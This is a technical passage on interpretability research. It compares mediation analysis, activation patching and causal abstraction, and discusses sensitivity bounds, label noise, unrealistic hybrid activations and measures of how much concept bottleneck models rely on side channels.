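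They found this false rule in a real model, Pythia-1B, using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. They also tested a more plausible hypothesis, that Llama 3.1 8B uses a carry variable when it adds. Adding 27 and 64 carries a 1 from the units to the tens and gives 91. Replacing that carry with the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 should change the answer to 81. Rotations alone had failed to find a carry variable, but the slightly more flexible map found one that worked well on held-out problems.

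Two further checks suggest that the model does not use this variable. First, the direction that separated problems with and without a carry was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. The two directions could be aligned for subject-verb number agreement, where a model does use the variable. Second, when the researchers removed the two dimensions entirely, accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. They note that other components may have compensated, so this result is strong evidence but not proof.

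Mediation analysis has the same weakness when a search chooses the mediator. Patching a parasite feature changes the output, so its PIE can be large even if the network never uses it. Concept layers built in during training are less prone to this problem because each concept's position is fixed before the test. For concepts found after training, a high score needs support from a random-network control, new inputs and a test that removes the feature.

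### The three methods compared

| Method | Question | Intervention | Output | What a perfect score licenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation analysis | How much of the effect passes through the concept layer, and how much around it? | Change the input but hold the whole layer at baseline, then do the reverse | NDE, PIE and INT, in units of the model's output | If the NDE is zero for every pair in both directions, these inputs affect the output only through the layer. The concepts may still not match their names. |
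| Activation patching | Which components matter for a behaviour? | Replace a component's activation with its value from another run | Output lost (noising) or gained (denoising) | If the effect equals the total effect, patching this component is enough to remove or produce the whole difference between the two inputs. Other components may be able to do the same. |
| Causal abstraction | Do the variables affect the output as a named causal model predicts? | Make the same swap in the network and in the causal model | Interchange intervention accuracy | At 100%, the final answers match the predictions for the swaps tested. A bypass may still change the scores behind those answers, and a learned map may have created the match. |

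## How wrong could an estimated direct effect be?

An analyst who can overwrite a network's activations can calculate the natural direct effect (NDE) exactly for one pair of inputs. Auditors often have less access. They may have only a log of photographs, concept labels and answers, or a service that returns only the answer. They must then estimate the NDE by comparing different photographs, and the estimate can be too high or too low.

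### What an estimate from recorded data assumes

Suppose the exposure is belly colour, white at baseline and yellow after the change, and the log contains many photographs of each kind. The standard estimate is

estimated NDE = Σ_c [E(Y | x, c) − E(Y | x′, c)] × P(c | x′)

The bracket compares the average output for yellow-bellied and white-bellied photographs with the same concept values c. The weight P(c | x′) is the share of white-bellied photographs with those values.

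Ding and VanderWeele (2016), in *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding*, follow Pearl in listing four independence assumptions that make this estimate correct on average. Three of the assumptions each rule out one kind of hidden common cause, and the fourth is a "cross-world" condition. The table lists all four with three further requirements.

| Assumption | If every activation can be read and set | If only recorded data are available |
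|---|---|---|
| No hidden common cause of the exposure and the output | Holds, because the analyst chooses both inputs | Fails if most yellow birds appear at feeders and the feeder affects the answer |
| No hidden common cause of the exposure and the concepts | Holds for the same reason | Fails if the feeder affects the concept values |
| No hidden common cause of the concepts and the output | Not needed, because the analyst sets the concepts | Fails if lighting affects both |
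| Cross-world independence | Not needed, because the hybrid run gives the output directly | Cannot be tested |
| No common cause of the concepts and the output that the exposure changes | Not needed, because the analyst sets the concepts | Fails if an early layer feeds both routes |
| Overlap: concept values that occur at baseline also occur with the changed input | Not needed | Fails if the concept always changes with the input |
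| Correct concept values | Holds for the model's own scores | Fails for human labels and probe outputs that contain errors |

The estimate requires the cross-world assumption, which is that two facts about the same photograph are unrelated: the output it would give with a yellow belly and the concepts fixed at c, and the concept values it would have with a white belly. The two facts belong to conflicting exposures, so no experiment on patients can test or enforce the assumption, as Miles, Kanki and colleagues (2015) explain in *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect*. It may well be false in a network, since a sharp photograph could produce both higher concept scores and a stronger response to them. A false assumption does no harm when a hybrid run is possible, because the run measures the result for each photograph.

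A shared early feature can hide a bypass completely. Let the exposure x be 0 or 1, and let U be a lighting effect that varies between photographs. An early layer computes W = x + U and passes it to both the concept score C and the bypass B. The output is Y = B, so the concept score has no effect on it. Patching would give an NDE of 1 and an indirect effect of 0. But in the log, C and Y are always equal, so photographs with the same concept score have the same output whether the belly is yellow or white. The estimated NDE is therefore 0, and the concept appears to explain the whole effect. Researchers with full access make the same mistake if they regress on stored activations instead of patching.

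Recording W would not solve the problem in a medical study, because W is a recanting witness and no patient can show both of its values. With read-only access to a network, we can record both values, one from each version of the photograph, but not the hybrid output.

The auditor's ability to set the concepts matters most. If a service lets users override every concept score, and those scores are the whole concept layer, the auditor can do the hybrid run by submitting x with the scores returned for x′. If the service returns scores but accepts no edits, the auditor can't observe Y(x, C(x′)). If it returns only answers, the auditor also has to supply the concept values, from human labels or a separate detector. A claim about birds, rather than about the classifier, needs all the assumptions however open the model is.

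### How strong would a hidden common cause have to be?

Sensitivity analysis supposes that a hidden common cause exists and recalculates the effect for different strengths. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, do this for a linear model with a randomised exposure:

C = a·x + e_C

Y = d·x + b·C + e_Y

Here d is the direct effect, a·b is the indirect effect, and the two error terms contain everything else that influences the concept and the output. If a hidden cause such as lighting influences both, the errors are correlated. The sensitivity parameter ρ is that correlation. For a given ρ, the indirect effect is

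a × (σ_Y/σ_C) × [r − ρ√((1 − r²)/(1 − ρ²))]

where σ_Y and σ_C are the standard deviations of the output and the concept after accounting for the exposure, and r is the correlation between what remains of each. The data determine everything in the formula except ρ. Suppose a = 1, the two standard deviations are equal, r = 0.6 and the total effect is 1:

| Assumed ρ | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
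|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | −0.47 | 1.47 |

The usual estimate assumes that the error correlation ρ is 0. The indirect effect is zero when ρ equals r, so r measures how much error correlation would overturn the conclusion.

Imai and colleagues applied the method to an experiment in which 136 students watched a news report that presented a Ku Klux Klan rally either as a free-speech issue or as a threat to public order. The public-order version lowered tolerance for the Klan by 0.540 points, of which 0.510 appeared to pass through the importance viewers gave to public order, leaving a direct effect of −0.030. But the experiment randomised only the news report, not the viewers' attitudes, so political ideology could influence both those attitudes and tolerance.

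The indirect effect is zero when ρ is −0.68, which makes the whole −0.540 direct, and it changes sign only at lower values. To judge whether such a value is plausible, Imai and colleagues express ρ² as the share of the unexplained variation in the mediator that the hidden cause accounts for, multiplied by the corresponding share for the outcome. Since 0.68² is 0.46, ideology would have to account for, say, 68% of the unexplained variation in each. Sampling error makes the result less secure, because the 95% confidence interval for the indirect effect includes zero once ρ falls to about −0.49.

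Without an assumption about the hidden cause, the data are compatible with any ρ between −1 and 1 and with an indirect effect of any size. The method also doesn't allow for common causes that the exposure changes, such as the early feature W, so it is a poor fit for a network's own activations. *Semiparametric Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation in Linear Models* (2026) drops the requirement that errors be normally distributed. It also allows the mediator's effect to differ between exposure groups, which requires a separate ρ for each group, but it still assumes a constant slope within each group.

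### A bound on the risk ratio

Ding and VanderWeele's method needs no linear model. It works with risk ratios, where an NDE of 2 means that the direct route doubles the probability of the outcome. On this scale the direct and indirect effects multiply to give the total effect. The analyst chooses two numbers to describe the hidden cause U:

- RR_UY is the largest factor by which U can change the probability of the outcome, with the changed input and the mediator held fixed.
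- RR_AU is the largest factor by which any value of U can be more common with the changed input than at baseline, among cases with the same mediator value.

RR_AU can exceed 1 even when the exposure is random. Suppose the "yellow belly" score is high if the belly is yellow or the light is warm. A white-bellied bird with a high score must have been in warm light, while a yellow-bellied bird with the same score may have been in any light. Comparing belly colours among birds with the same high score therefore also compares lighting, an error called collider bias.

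The two numbers combine into a bounding factor:

BF = (RR_AU × RR_UY) / (RR_AU + RR_UY − 1)

true NDE ≥ estimated NDE / BF

If both numbers are 2, BF is 4/3, so the true NDE is at least three quarters of the estimate. If either number is 1, BF is 1 and the hidden cause cannot lower the estimate.

Ding and VanderWeele apply this to a study of a genetic variant, smoking and lung cancer. The variant might raise cancer risk by making people smoke more, or by another route. The estimated NDE was 1.72, with a confidence interval from 1.34 to 2.21, and the estimated indirect effect was 1.03. With both sensitivity parameters at 2, the NDE would still be at least 1.72/(4/3) = 1.29. A hidden cause could reduce it to 1, meaning no direct effect, only if both parameters exceeded 1.72 and the larger was at least about 2.83. Two parameters of about 2.83 would be enough, but if one were only 2, the other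 would have to be about 6.1.

This bound limits the NDE only from below, so it can show that a bypass is real but not that it is small. It also assumes that U is unrelated to the exposure and that the cross-world assumption would hold if U were known. *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (Peña, 2021) covers the case where the exposure and the outcome share a hidden cause, as in the feeder example. It uses a different pair of parameters, the highest and lowest probabilities of the outcome across all values of the hidden cause and the exposure. Peña's interval for a total effect always includes no effect, because the method places no limit on how closely the hidden cause is related to the exposure.

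### Bounds that need fewer assumptions

An analyst who has no basis for choosing such parameters can report every value compatible with the data, but this range is often wide. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (Richardson, Hudgens and colleagues, 2014) gives a hypothetical example of 2,000 HIV patients, 1,400 of whom chose to take the drug AZT. 500 patients died in each group, so the risk of death was 48 percentage points lower among those who took the drug. With no assumption about who chose it, the drug's total effect on that risk could be anything from a 70-point decrease to a 30-point increase.

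If we drop only the cross-world assumption, the estimate could be wrong by much less. Suppose a classifier answers "goldfinch" for 10% of baseline photographs, and its concept is present in 20% of them. With the changed input, it answers "goldfinch" 30% of the time when the concept is absent and 90% when it is present. The standard estimate of the hybrid rate is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 42%, so the estimated NDE is 42 − 10 = 32 points.

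Without the cross-world assumption, we know the size of each group of photographs but not how much the groups overlap. The concept is absent at baseline in 80% of photographs, and 30% would get the answer "goldfinch" with the concept held absent, so between 10% and 30% of all photographs are in both groups. The concept is present at baseline in 20%, and 90% would get that answer with it held present, so between 10% and 20% are in both. Adding the two overlaps gives a hybrid rate between 20% and 50%, and therefore an NDE between 10 and 40 points. Even the lower bound is above zero, so the bypass has an effect if the other assumptions hold.

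Breum, Didelez and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds for causal mediation effects*, compare these bounds with wider ones that assume only a randomised exposure. Their data come from a trial in which infants at high risk of peanut allergy either ate or avoided peanuts. Among the 530 infants they analysed, 13.7% of those who avoided peanuts developed the allergy and 1.9% of those who ate them did, a risk difference of 0.118. The mediator was an antibody ratio that reflects the immune system's adaptation.

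The estimated direct effect was 0.066, more than half of the total effect. Assuming only randomisation, the true direct effect could lie anywhere between −0.322 and 0.413. Dropping only the cross-world assumption gave a much narrower range, which was mostly positive but included zero. Breum and colleagues recommend reporting the estimate with both sets of bounds to show how much the conclusion depends on each assumption.

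They also consider separable effects, which avoid the cross-world assumption by imagining that the exposure has two components, one that acts only through the mediator and one that bypasses it. With a hidden common cause and a single mediator, the bounds were the same as for natural effects. In a network, however, a hybrid run actually implements the two components.

### Concept labels with a hidden cause of their own

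A hidden cause unrelated to a concept can affect both the image and the human concept label. For instance, warm light may make annotators more likely to mark a belly as yellow, and a model trained on those labels will learn to detect warm light as part of "yellow belly". Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, write the recorded label as c = d + h(u), where d is the part of the concept that relates to the species and h(u) is what the hidden cause u adds.

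They found signs of the problem in the bird dataset. If an attribute's label reflected only the bird's species, the species should predict the label at least as well as the photograph does. For 112 of the 312 attributes in the full dataset, the photograph predicted the label better. Label noise could explain this, as could a hidden cause that affects both the photographs and the labels.

Their remedy borrows from instrumental variables, a method that uses a variable related to the cause of interest but unrelated to the hidden cause. The species label plays that role:

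1. Predict each concept label from the species, which gives the average label for that species.
2. Train a network to predict these averages from the photograph.
3. Train the final classifier on the predicted averages.

The averages don't reflect u if u is unrelated to the species. In simulations where the true concepts were known, ordinary training remained biased however much data it used, while the corrected procedure came closer to the truth. It recovered the concepts perfectly only when the hidden cause and the species affected separate directions of the data.

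The correction makes the labels less suitable for measuring bypass, because they then describe species instead of photographs. For example, a goldfinch with a white belly in a particular photograph gets the species' average value for "yellow belly". Majority-vote labels have the same weakness, as Saralajew and colleagues noted. The correction also fails if the hidden cause is related to the species, as when water birds usually appear against water.

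Bahadori and Heckerman also allow a direct path from image to species. They fit the concept path first, then fit a second network to what is left over. This attributes anything either path could explain to the concepts, so the remainder measures what the concepts can't explain and may understate how much a trained model relies on a side channel.

### Noisy labels can create an apparent bypass

Random errors in concept labels usually make a bypass look larger. Suppose a linear model has no bypass: the exposure x raises the concept C by a, and each unit of C raises the output by b. The recorded label is C* = C + noise, where the noise is unrelated to everything else, and an analyst regresses the output on x and C*.

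Among photographs with the same exposure, let the true concept have a variance of 4 and the noise a variance of 1. The recorded label then has a variance of 5, of which only 4/5 reflects real differences. This share is the conditional reliability, λ = 0.8. The noise does not affect the output, so the covariance between C* and Y is the same as for the true concept, 4b. The estimated slope is the covariance divided by the variance:

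4b/5 = 0.8b

The noise does not change the average effect of the exposure on the label, which is still a, or the total effect, ab. The regression therefore gives

estimated indirect effect = λab

estimated direct effect = ab − λab = (1 − λ)ab

With a = b = 1, a fully mediated effect of 1 appears as 0.8 indirect and 0.2 direct. More photographs would make the estimate more precise without removing the error.

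The relevant reliability is the conditional one, which is lower than the overall reliability if the exposure changes the concept. If differences between the exposure groups add another 4 to the variance, the overall reliability is 8/9, or 0.89. An analyst who used that figure would expect a false direct effect of 0.11 instead of 0.20. The analyst can estimate λ from two independent sets of labels for the same photographs, then correct the estimated indirect effect by dividing it by λ. The exact correction is different for yes-or-no labels, because an error can only turn a yes into a no or the reverse.

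Label noise inflates the estimated bypass in this example, but it may not under other conditions. If the model has a true direct effect d, the estimate is d + (1 − λ)ab. With d = −0.2, ab = 1 and λ = 0.8, the estimate is zero, so noise hides a real direct effect that opposes the effect through the concepts. If there are several correlated concepts, noise in one label may shift that concept's effect to another concept instead of to the bypass.

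Errors that are related to the output can also reduce the estimated bypass. Annotators who know the species may mark its typical features whether or not those features are visible. Their labels then predict the species better than the visible features would, so the estimate attributes part of the bypass's effect to the concepts.

An imprecise exposure can have the same result. *Bounding the approximate interventionist direct effect using causal mediation analysis* considers a recorded exposure that only roughly tracks the unobserved component acting directly on the outcome. Suppose an edit to the photograph is meant to switch on a colour signal in the side channel, but the signal is on in 90% of edited photographs and 20% of unedited ones. The edit then raises the probability that the signal is on by only 0.7. If the edit has an NDE of 0.21, the signal's own direct effect is 0.21/0.7 = 0.30.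 This calculation assumes that the edit affects the output only through the concepts and the signal, and that the signal is unrelated to the concepts once we know whether the photograph was edited.

### Hybrid states that the model never produces

Full access removes these problems, but hybrid runs can still be unrealistic, and the resulting error can be large. Consider the output

Y = C + 3 × max(0, B − C)

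Suppose the concept C and the bypass B are equal on every real photograph. The second term is then zero on those photographs, and the output is C. Changing both from 0 to 1 gives a total effect of 1. But the hybrid run sets C to 0 and B to 1, which gives an output of 3. The NDE is therefore 3, three times the total effect, and comes entirely from the second term, which is zero on every real photograph.

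An NDE of 3 is misleading as a description of how the model classifies ordinary photographs, but it correctly predicts what will happen if a user sets the concept to 0 by hand. The other hybrid run, with C = 1 and B = 0, gives an output of 1, so the pure indirect effect equals the total effect. The mediated interaction is −3, which is large enough to be a reason to check whether the hybrid states are realistic.

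Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily an intervention can produce activations that would not occur naturally. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a circle of radius r, with one activation at the far right and another at the top. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the first with the vertical coordinate of the second gives a point r√2 from the centre, about 41% farther than any natural activation. Among convex shapes, only a box aligned with the coordinates avoids this. For a concept layer, a box would mean that every combination of concept and bypass values could occur naturally.

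They then compared natural activations in language models with activations altered by three techniques: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping variables found by distributed alignment search. They measured how far one set of activations would have to move to match the other. For all three techniques, this distance was larger than the distance between sets of natural activations. This doesn't make the techniques invalid, because the difference may not affect later layers.

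In a small constructed circuit, a positive score meant class A, and natural examples of class B scored zero. Adding the average difference between the classes raised both class B examples above zero, as hoped, but for one of them the entire score came from a unit that was inactive on every natural example. In a second circuit, an altered activation gave the expected class in some contexts and an unrelated class in others, which a test in a single context would have missed.

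Grant and colleagues suggest finding the natural activations closest to the hybrid one, estimating the directions in which they vary, and separating the part of the hybrid that lies outside those directions. The next step is to add that part to many ordinary activations. If the outputs hardly change, that part is probably harmless, though it could still change outputs in contexts the test didn't cover. A simpler check is to look for units that are active in the hybrid run but never in ordinary runs.

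They also reduced the problem by training the alignment search to keep swapped activations close to natural ones. On artificial data, the distance between the two fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy on the swaps stayed above 99%. Alignments with smaller distances tended to work better on classes outside their training data. This method suits concepts found by a search. With a fixed concept layer, the main options are to choose more closely matched input pairs and to report how unusual the swapped activations are.

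### Variation between prompts and settings

The number of input pairs needed for a reliable average depends on how much the effect varies between pairs. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* measured the effect of patching each connection in GPT-2 small separately for each prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With a common shortcut that estimates effects from gradients instead of running every patch, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

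If the standard deviation of a concept layer's NDE were half its mean, the standard error of the average over n independent pairs would be about 0.5/√n of the mean, or 16% with 10 pairs and 5% with 100. If the standard deviation equalled the mean, the same precision would take four times as many pairs. Prompts built from one template are not fully independent, so the real error may be larger.

The study then tested how this variation affects circuit discovery in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three language tasks. The researchers drew 100 new samples with replacement from each dataset and searched for a circuit using each sample. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections both share divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap was 0.561 for these samples, and about 0.8 when the researchers instead generated new datasets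 or paraphrased the prompts.

Changing the method had larger effects. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the researchers compared the circuits from seven configurations with a typical circuit for each task. On a year-comparison task, one configuration's circuit had an overlap of only 0.086 with the typical one. In GPT-2 small, the circuits also changed with the amount of noise used to corrupt the prompt.

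These figures overstate the problem for a fixed concept layer, because circuit discovery uses a threshold to decide which connections to keep, and a small change in a score can reverse that decision. But the variation between prompts and the dependence on the replacement value arise before that step, so they affect both measurements.

### What to vary and report

For an estimate made by patching:

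- Report the number of input pairs, the spread of the NDE across them, and a confidence interval from resampling whole pairs. If several pairs share a template, resample templates.
- Repeat the measurement on paraphrased or newly collected inputs, and with at least one other reasonable baseline or replacement value.
- Report how far the hybrid activations lie from natural ones, compared with the usual distance between natural activations, and repeat the test in several contexts.
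- If gradients replace exact patches, run exact patches on a subset and report the difference.

For an estimate made from labels, probes or recorded outputs:

- State which assumptions in the table above are doubtful for the data at hand.
- Report the value of ρ, or of Ding and VanderWeele's two parameters, at which the conclusion would change, and name a plausible hidden cause for comparison.
- Give the bounds without the cross-world assumption and the bounds with randomisation alone.
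- Estimate the conditional reliability of the concept labels from a second set of labels, and show the direct effect before and after correction.

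## How much do models with a side channel rely on it?

Designers add a side channel because missing concepts limit accuracy. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, for example, the task is to sort small pictures into ten kinds of clothing and accessories, using eight broad concepts such as "tops" and "shoes". Trousers, dresses, coats and bags each have their own combination of concepts, but T-shirts, pullovers and shirts share one combination, and sandals, sneakers and ankle boots share another. Using only these concepts, even a classifier that predicts them all perfectly has to guess within each group of three, so it gets 60% of pictures right on average. CREAM, the paper's own design, reached 57.1% when trained without a side channel and 92.4% with one, compared with 92.7% for an ordinary network.

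The gap is also large on photographs. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) kept only 22 of the 112 bird attributes. A model restricted to those attributes identified 49.0% of birds, and their model with a side channel identified 68.2%.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that the side channel does not cause incomplete explanations, because no concept-based model can fully explain its predictions when concepts are missing. But the answers of a strict bottleneck that passes on only yes-or-no concept values follow entirely from those values, even when many of the answers are wrong. Adding a side channel improves accuracy but makes the answers depend less completely on the concept values, and how much less has to be measured.

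### What the side channel contains

| Form | What the side channel holds | How it affects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Residual embedding | A vector of unnamed numbers | The final stage reads it next to the concept scores |
| Concept embeddings | Two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent" | The concept score sets the mixture of the two, and the final stage reads the mixture |
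| Rule selector | A choice among logical rules learned in training | The model applies the chosen rule to the concepts |

In a model with concept embeddings, a score of 0.9 for "yellow belly" gives the final stage 0.9 × (present vector) + 0.1 × (absent vector). The model computes both vectors from the photograph, so this mixture can differ between two birds with the same score. Setting the score to 0 leaves only the absent vector, which still carries information from the photograph.

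The user can read the rule that a rule selector picks, which makes the model look more transparent, but Debot and Marra point out that an unexplained network chooses the rule. Suppose all five concepts are present and the selected rule is "yes if all five are present". The rules "yes if the first is present" and "always yes" would have given the same answer, and the user cannot tell why the model chose one over another.

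### Switching the side channel off

Debot and Marra compare a model's answers in two modes. In default mode, the side channel takes its value from the input. In bottleneck mode, it takes a value that does not depend on the input, in principle a random draw from its values across the training data, so the input can affect the answer only through the concepts. Their Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which the two modes give the same label.

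The same comparison gives them a training penalty:

loss = task error + α × concept error + β × (difference between the two modes' probabilities)

A larger β pushes the model to give similar answers with and without the side channel. The penalty compares probabilities, not labels, so it still applies when both modes give the same label. For example, if the probability of "goldfinch" is 0.9 in default mode and 0.6 in bottleneck mode, the score counts this as an agreement, but a penalty based on the absolute difference adds 0.3β to the loss.

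The paper's example of a confidence interval for the score is too narrow. For a score of 60% on 1,000 test inputs, it gives a 95% interval of 58% to 62%, citing Hoeffding's inequality:

P(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 with n = 1,000 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2,000) = 0.043, so the interval is about 55.7% to 64.3%. Guaranteeing a margin of 2 points this way would take about 4,600 inputs. The usual normal approximation, which is less conservative, still gives a margin of 3 points.

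### Heavy use even when the concepts suffice

Debot and Marra tested five designs on two datasets, CelebA and MNIST-Addition. CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The models predicted whether a face was labelled male, young or attractive from the other facial attributes, which do not fully determine the answer. In MNIST-Addition, the input is two handwritten digits and the answer is their sum. The concepts are the values of the two digits, which fully determine the answer.

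Models trained only for accuracy had low scores on CelebA, where the side channel supplies missing information, and on MNIST-Addition, even when their final stage was a neural network that could have learned to add the digits from the concepts. With the penalty, those models became almost independent of the side channel and stayed accurate, so their earlier reliance on it was avoidable. Ordinary training rewards a correct answer by either route and does not favour the concepts.

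On CelebA, the designer can choose how much accuracy to give up by adjusting the penalty weight. The drop can be small, as in one model with a linear final layer, which had an accuracy of 84.94% without the penalty and 84.75% with it. For predicting "young", many of the largest weights in the version without the penalty were on unnamed neurons, while those in the penalised version were on concepts such as "gray hair".

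Part of the measured improvement may come from the choice of replacement value. For unpenalised models with embeddings, Debot and Marra replaced the side channel with the average training embedding, which may not resemble any real embedding. A model could respond erratically to it, which would lower the score. For penalised models, they used a vector learned during training, which the penalty had adjusted to make the two modes agree. Scoring both kinds of model with side-channel values from other real inputs would make the comparison fairer.

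### How the score differs from a direct effect

The natural direct effect (NDE) compares two inputs while the concepts stay at baseline. SIS uses one input, keeps its concepts, and removes the side channel. In the toy model Y = 2C + B + 3CB, removing the side channel from the changed run by setting B to 0 lowers the output from 6 to 2. This drop of 4 equals the total direct effect, which includes the interaction, while the NDE is only 1. The match depends on replacing B with its value on the baseline input. Using an average over the training data would usually give a different result.

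The two measures also cover different information. Suppose the side channel encodes the shape of the head but no colours. Recolouring the belly then gives an NDE of zero, although removing the side channel might change the predicted species of many birds. SIS better summarises everything the channel contributes, while the NDE is better for testing whether the effect of a particular input change can bypass the concepts.

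SIS counts only label changes, so it can miss a large effect on confidence. In the earlier example Y = 10C + 9B, where C and B are each −1 or +1, the sign of Y always matches the sign of C. If B is equally often −1 and +1, replacing it with its average of 0 never changes the label. SIS is therefore 100%, although the bypass accounts for 47% of the change in the logit difference when both variables switch.

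Agreement by chance can inflate the score too. Suppose a model uses only its side channel to label 80% of faces "young", and labels every face "young" when the channel is off. The two modes agree on 80% of faces, although the concepts play no part. The score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much agreement a constant answer would achieve. Reporting the average difference in probabilities between the two modes would also show changes in confidence.

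### Extra computing power instead of missing information

Linear models relied on the side channel in MNIST-Addition for a different reason. The concepts contained all the necessary information, but a linear layer could not combine them correctly. As a result, the only accurate linear models were completely dependent on the side channel, and those independent of it were very inaccurate.

The earlier example from Debot and Marra, in which the answer is "yes" if exactly one of two concepts is present (exclusive-or), shows why. A linear layer would need each concept alone to push the score above zero from a negative starting point. Two such pushes together would raise it even further, but the answer should then be "no". The side channel can solve this by working out two combinations in advance:

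| Concept 1 | Concept 2 | z₁: only concept 1 | z₂: only concept 2 | Score z₁ + z₂ − 0.5 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | No |

The side channel adds no information beyond the concepts, yet the final layer does not use them. If the four cases are equally common, fixing z₁ and z₂ at any constant values gives the same answer for every input, so SIS is 50%. The NDE equals the total effect for every pair of inputs.

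Designers often choose a linear final layer because people can read its weights, but the example shows that this choice can increase reliance on unnamed variables. A small neural network in its place would remove the need for the side channel, but users could no longer easily see how the concepts combine. The rule selector should avoid this problem, since a set of rules can express exclusive-or. But in Debot and Marra's main experiment, the selector did not learn suitable rules for adding digits. When they supplied rules from a decision tree, it became almost perfectly accurate and almost independent of its side channel.

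An older measure gives the opposite verdict on the exclusive-or model. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, defined a completeness score:

completeness = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

Here I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The numerator is how much the concepts c reveal about the answer y, and the denominator is how much the concepts and the input x together reveal about it. The score is 1 if the input adds nothing. To estimate the score, Havasi and colleagues train a small network to guess the side channel's contents from the concepts, then compare predictions made from the guessed contents with those made from the real ones.

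In the exclusive-or model, the guess is always right, so the completeness score is 1 even though the answer comes entirely from the side channel. Havasi and colleagues also suggest using the score to see how much a model relies on its side channel, and Debot and Marra are right to object to that use. The score is still useful for deciding whether to collect more concepts. On the bird data, Havasi and colleagues found that it rose towards 1 as they added groups of attributes.

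Measures of leakage, the extra information inside concept scores, can also miss a bypass. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one design scored 0.0017 for leakage about the answer, compared with 0.0523 for a standard concept bottleneck. Its score was low because the model predicted the answer from the image rather than from its concepts.

### Dropping the side channel at random

During training, CREAM switches off the whole side channel with probability p. When the channel is off, the model has to give the best answer it can from the concepts alone.

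Random dropping does not stop the model from using the side channel when it is available. On the clothing task with eight concepts, accuracy stayed close to that of an ordinary network even with p near 1. Random dropping trains the model to work without the channel, but, unlike Debot and Marra's penalty, it does not penalise the model when its answers with and without the channel differ. In their own comparison on CelebA, random dropping increased independence less than the penalty did.

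The side channel seems to fill only the gaps in the concepts. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that shuffling the side channel's values among test pictures lowered accuracy by 35 percentage points to about 57%, almost exactly the accuracy of the version trained without a side channel. The side channel's output was also nearly constant for trousers and dresses, which the concepts identify, but varied for T-shirts and shirts, which they do not. With three added concepts for the season, which made the set complete, shuffling lowered accuracy by only 3 points.

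The paper's main measure, Concept Channel Importance, was 0.80 for the incomplete set. It is the concepts' share of the model's predictive value, where v is how much the loss falls when the model has the listed information:

concepts' value = v(concepts) + ½ × [v(both) − v(concepts) − v(side channel)]

The bracketed term is an interaction, which the measure splits equally between the concepts and the side channel. The measure can therefore be 0.80 even if shuffling the side channel causes a 35-point loss.

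The researchers recommend keeping the measure above 0.5, but this is a low bar for an explanation because it requires only that the concepts contribute more than the side channel. Accuracy can also stay stable while a model shifts heavily towards the side channel. When the researchers removed bird attributes group by group, accuracy barely changed until more than 55% were gone, but with p = 0.1 the measure fell below 0.5 once about 40% were gone. With p = 0.8, it stayed above 0.5 with only about a tenth of the attributes left.

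### Making the side channel independent of the concepts

Another approach tries to stop the side channel from duplicating the concepts. In *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) compared several ways to do this. The most effective was a penalty on the mutual information between the side channel and the concepts, which is zero only if the two are statistically independent.

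They tested the result by replacing one part at a time. Giving the model the concepts predicted for another, randomly chosen photograph is the same hybrid run that the NDE uses. These are the accuracies on birds with majority-vote labels, where the attributes fully determine the species:

| Model | Ordinary run | Correct concepts supplied | Concepts from another photograph | Random side channel |
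|---|---|---|---|---|
| No side channel | 75% | 99% | 2% | – |
| Unconstrained side channel | 79% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
| Mutual-information penalty | 76% | 96% | 19% | 44% |

The unconstrained model still identified 75% of birds when its concepts described a different bird, so the side channel almost entirely determined its answers. Yet supplying correct concepts raised its accuracy from 79% to 93%, and someone who tested only corrections could have concluded that the model relied on its concepts.

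Havasi and colleagues had earlier reported a more reassuring result. Correcting concepts remained effective in models with a side channel, which they took to answer the worry that the side channel might encode the label. But correct concepts usually agree with the side channel, so this test rarely puts the two routes in conflict. Supplying wrong concepts creates that conflict and shows which route prevails.

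The penalty reduced reliance on the side channel but didn't eliminate it, since a random side channel still lowered accuracy from 76% to 44%. It worked better for grading arthritis on a four-level scale from knee X-rays, where a random side channel lowered accuracy only from 67% to 66%. But it did little to reduce reliance for birds when each photograph had its own, noisier attribute labels. When given another photograph's concepts, the penalised model still identified 54% of birds, compared with 73% in an ordinary run. Zabounidis and colleagues suggest that models learn to ignore concepts that are too noisy to help.

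Debot and Marra argue that independence is the wrong target, because a side channel can be independent of the concepts and still determine much of the answer by carrying other information about the task. Independence can also do harm if the concepts are complete, because a rule selector independent of them then has no information relevant to the task and has to choose rules at random. Independence is most useful when the side channel is meant to supply only what the concepts lack.

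### Letting corrections update the side channel

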